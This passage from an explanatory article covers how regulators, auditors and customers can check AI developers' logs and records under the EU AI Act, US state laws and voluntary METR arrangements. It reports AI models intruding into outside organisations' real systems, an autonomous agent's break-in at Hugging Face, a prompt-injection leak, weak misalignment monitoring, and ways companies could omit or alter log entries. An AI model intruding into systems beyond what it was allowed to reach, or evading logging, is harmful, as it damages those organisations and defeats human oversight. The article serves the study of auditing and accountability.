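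Regulators can inspect original entries. Under Article 21, an authority that gives its reasons can demand the logs a provider controls, and deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. The authority sees the log as the company has kept it. If the provider and the deployer each hold a copy, the authority can compare them, but the Act doesn't require a second copy.

### What applies in December 2026

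The EU's logging duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them this year, though many guides still give the original date of 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

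Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had to document how they trained a model and how much computing they used. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand the documents and, in some circumstances, access to the model itself. The duties don't include logging what the developer's chips do each day, so keeping the million daily job records from the building with 10,000 AI chips would still be voluntary.

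The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The building could do that many in about 29 days if each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A developer could therefore train there for six weeks but declare only four, which would put the declared total just under the threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on computing figures that companies report themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical check. The US reporting rule ended when President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. Ansari notes that cloud companies' billing records could serve as one check, but each company sees only its own customers, and a developer that trains in its own data centre generates no such records.

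Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. Once the Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Delays to these standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. One European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached the formal draft stage in 2025. Following it would create the legal presumption only if Europe adopted it and the Commission listed it.

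Even a good logging standard may leave it unclear whose action an entry records. AI agents can pass tasks to other agents, and Otsuka and colleagues found no technical standard that covers the whole chain of delegation.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. All of this information comes from the companies themselves. The law prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects whistleblowers, so an employee who knows that a company's account is wrong can safely tell the authorities.

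Companies may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details from what they publish under SB 53. They must describe what they removed, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require them to give anyone a hash of that version. If a prosecutor asked for it in the fourth year, the company could hand over an edited copy, and nobody outside the company could tell. Publishing a hash of each full version would make such edits detectable and would cost almost nothing.

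New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The short deadline leaves a company less time to settle on an account that favors it, but the report still comes from the company.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced models will need an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to require one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits reveal will depend on whether auditors can choose records themselves and copy them directly from the company's systems. An auditor who works from extracts prepared by the company's staff still has to trust the company to select and copy the records accurately.

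| Law | Applies from | Can an outsider examine original records? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities can demand the logs |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | The Commission can demand documents and sometimes access to the model |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Not routinely; the state receives reports and summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not routinely; the state receives reports |
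| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An auditor may, depending on the access it gets |

### What stockbrokers have to keep

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, two ways to store electronic records. They can use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, which was the only choice until the SEC amended the rule in 2022. Or they can keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail that shows every change and deletion and, where applicable, who made it. The trail must contain enough information to re-create the original record.

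If the operator of the AI building used the second option and corrected a job record from 4,000 chips to 400, the log would have to show both numbers, the time of the correction and the name of the administrator who made it. The operator could still correct honest mistakes, which is awkward on a write-once disk.

The rule also requires either a senior executive of the firm or an outside party to sign an undertaking to give regulators the records they ask for. An outside party that can retrieve the records by itself is much more useful to a regulator who distrusts the firm. Using an executive costs less but leaves the regulator dependent on the firm's own staff. Firms must keep many communications for three years and some other records for six years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months.

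These rules work well for records that reach the archive, but a firm's archive could meet every storage requirement and still lack messages that employees sent elsewhere. Since December 2021, the SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms whose employees discussed business in private text messages and on apps such as WhatsApp.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The closest outside checks on AI developers have so far come from voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of its models, through automated reviews after the fact and controls that block some actions in advance. The report also discloses a failure of this monitoring. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic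 Risk Report* lists a section on "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the misalignment argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR did not inspect the logs or the monitoring system. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

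Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even the reviewers may have had too much confidence in the monitoring, since they saw only the examples that Anthropic had chosen to write down.

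An evaluator can reach a conclusion that a company won't like without seeing the original logs. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used additional non-public material to assess the company's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. But this finding doesn't show that any fact in the report was false, and METR could not have found a false log entry this way.

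Access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that it would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, which is better than silent omission, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of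 the withheld evidence. If METR also published hashes of the withheld files, a court or regulator that obtained the files years later could confirm that they were the ones METR had seen.

Simply preparing records for an outsider can expose mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

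The company then searched 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Nobody had tampered with the missing transcripts, and hashing every one would not have helped, because the mistake was in choosing where to look. An auditor who can request only the results of a company's search will inherit such mistakes. The review also raises a slight concern because Claude is from the same family as the models under investigation.

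OpenAI is trying a similar arrangement with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that the groups would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They will work in a secure area on the company's premises, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Both companies entered these arrangements by choice, and no law in the table requires them to continue.

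### How much an audit can assure

AI audits can differ greatly in how much access auditors get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. AAL-1 is an audit of particular AI systems over a limited period. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company, stay longer and rely less on what its managers tell them. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor.

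Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider AAL-4 not yet feasible, because an auditor at that level could not simply trust the company's logs and would also need a way to find machines it had not declared. Ansari's engineering analysis is consistent with this. It finds that the hardware most needed to verify a treaty is also the least mature. Ansari would accept tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can defeat.

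The levels are useful mainly because they discourage companies from presenting a modest check as a thorough one. An Illinois audit in 2028 could serve its legal purpose at a fairly low level, so a regulator that wanted protection against deliberate fraud would have to ask for a higher one.

### Safety checks on conversations the provider can't read

The companies that supply AI models also monitor their customers for misuse, which requires some record of what customers do. Businesses that want to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models must let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This lets investigators look back over a month of activity. A hospital or a bank may be unable to accept this because it has promised its patients or customers that nobody else will store their data.

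OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's existing checks for customers with zero data retention examine each exchange separately, so they can miss someone who spreads a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions. The new system looks for patterns across related exchanges. The text stays on the customer's machines or, in a version still under development, on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

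When the system detects a likely risk, OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it. OpenAI's staff don't see the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception because US law requires OpenAI to report them. OpenAI keeps these images for human review.

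Because the customer holds the evidence, one who is planning an attack can ignore the alert, delete the conversations and decline to share anything. OpenAI can still close the account, but it will have little to give an investigator. OpenAI could keep a hash of each conversation, with a random number mixed in so that nobody could guess short messages from their hashes. The hash would show whether text that a customer submitted in an appeal was the original, but it could not be used to recover deleted text.

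Customers need to know that the automated review does only what OpenAI describes. Protected hardware could provide evidence of this, but OpenAI did not mention any in its August announcement. It does use such hardware in Private Inference, a separate service it began testing with a few customers in November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes encrypted prompts in "attested confidential environments". In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues for running safety checks on such hardware too, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties.

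CORDE, the system that records everything an AI service sends out before sending it, may partly address the problem of appeals. Shiina and colleagues point out that even a narrowly limited safety signal reveals something about the user, so they want users to be able to read exactly what the provider received. After the leak in their café test, a second agent investigating inside the protected service identified the malicious instruction responsible and left the secret out of its report to the provider.

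### Can a deployer leave an event out of a tamper-evident log?

Deployers who want to back their claims with evidence can now use open-source logging tools. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes one by Brian Kuan, a Python package of about 5,300 lines that runs inside an AI agent and records its calls to tools and models, its access to data, and human approvals. Each record includes the hash of the previous one. Sensitive values appear only as hashes and redacted summaries, and a customer can check the chain without a key or an account.

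The package doesn't let an outsider verify that the deployer's records are complete. The deployer runs the agent and decides which of its functions the recorder covers, so an action outside those functions leaves no record. In Zorz's example, the deployer can also delete the records of an embarrassing day and recalculate the chain.

Kuan addresses deletion with an outside witness that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. The witness will catch later deletions but can't reveal actions that the recorder never covered. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service, which would at least give customers a witness that the deployer doesn't control.

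The same package can import records from gateways, the servers through which an agent's requests pass. If another company runs the gateway, a deployer can hide a request only by bypassing the gateway or getting that company's help.

| Arrangement | Can the deployer omit an event? |
|---|---|
| Recorder inside the agent | Yes, before or after recording it |
| The same, with an outside witness | Yes, before recording it or before the witness's next visit |
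| Records from a gateway that another company runs | Only if the request avoids the gateway or that company helps |
| CORDE | Not for data leaving the protected service, if its hardware and software work as intended |

The simpler tools can still help an honest deployer investigate an incident. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. According to the company's account, which Kuan cites, investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs and found it impractical to reconstruct its actions by hand. Orderly records, with a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere, would be useful in that situation, though a dishonest deployer could still leave things out.

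Most of halo-record's early users are engineers and security researchers trying it out. Kuan expects demand to come from insurers and from private standards such as AIUC-1, which he says now requires tamper-evident logging while an agent runs. That is more than Article 12 of the AI Act requires, but a deployer could meet a requirement worded that way by recording only some of the agent's actions.
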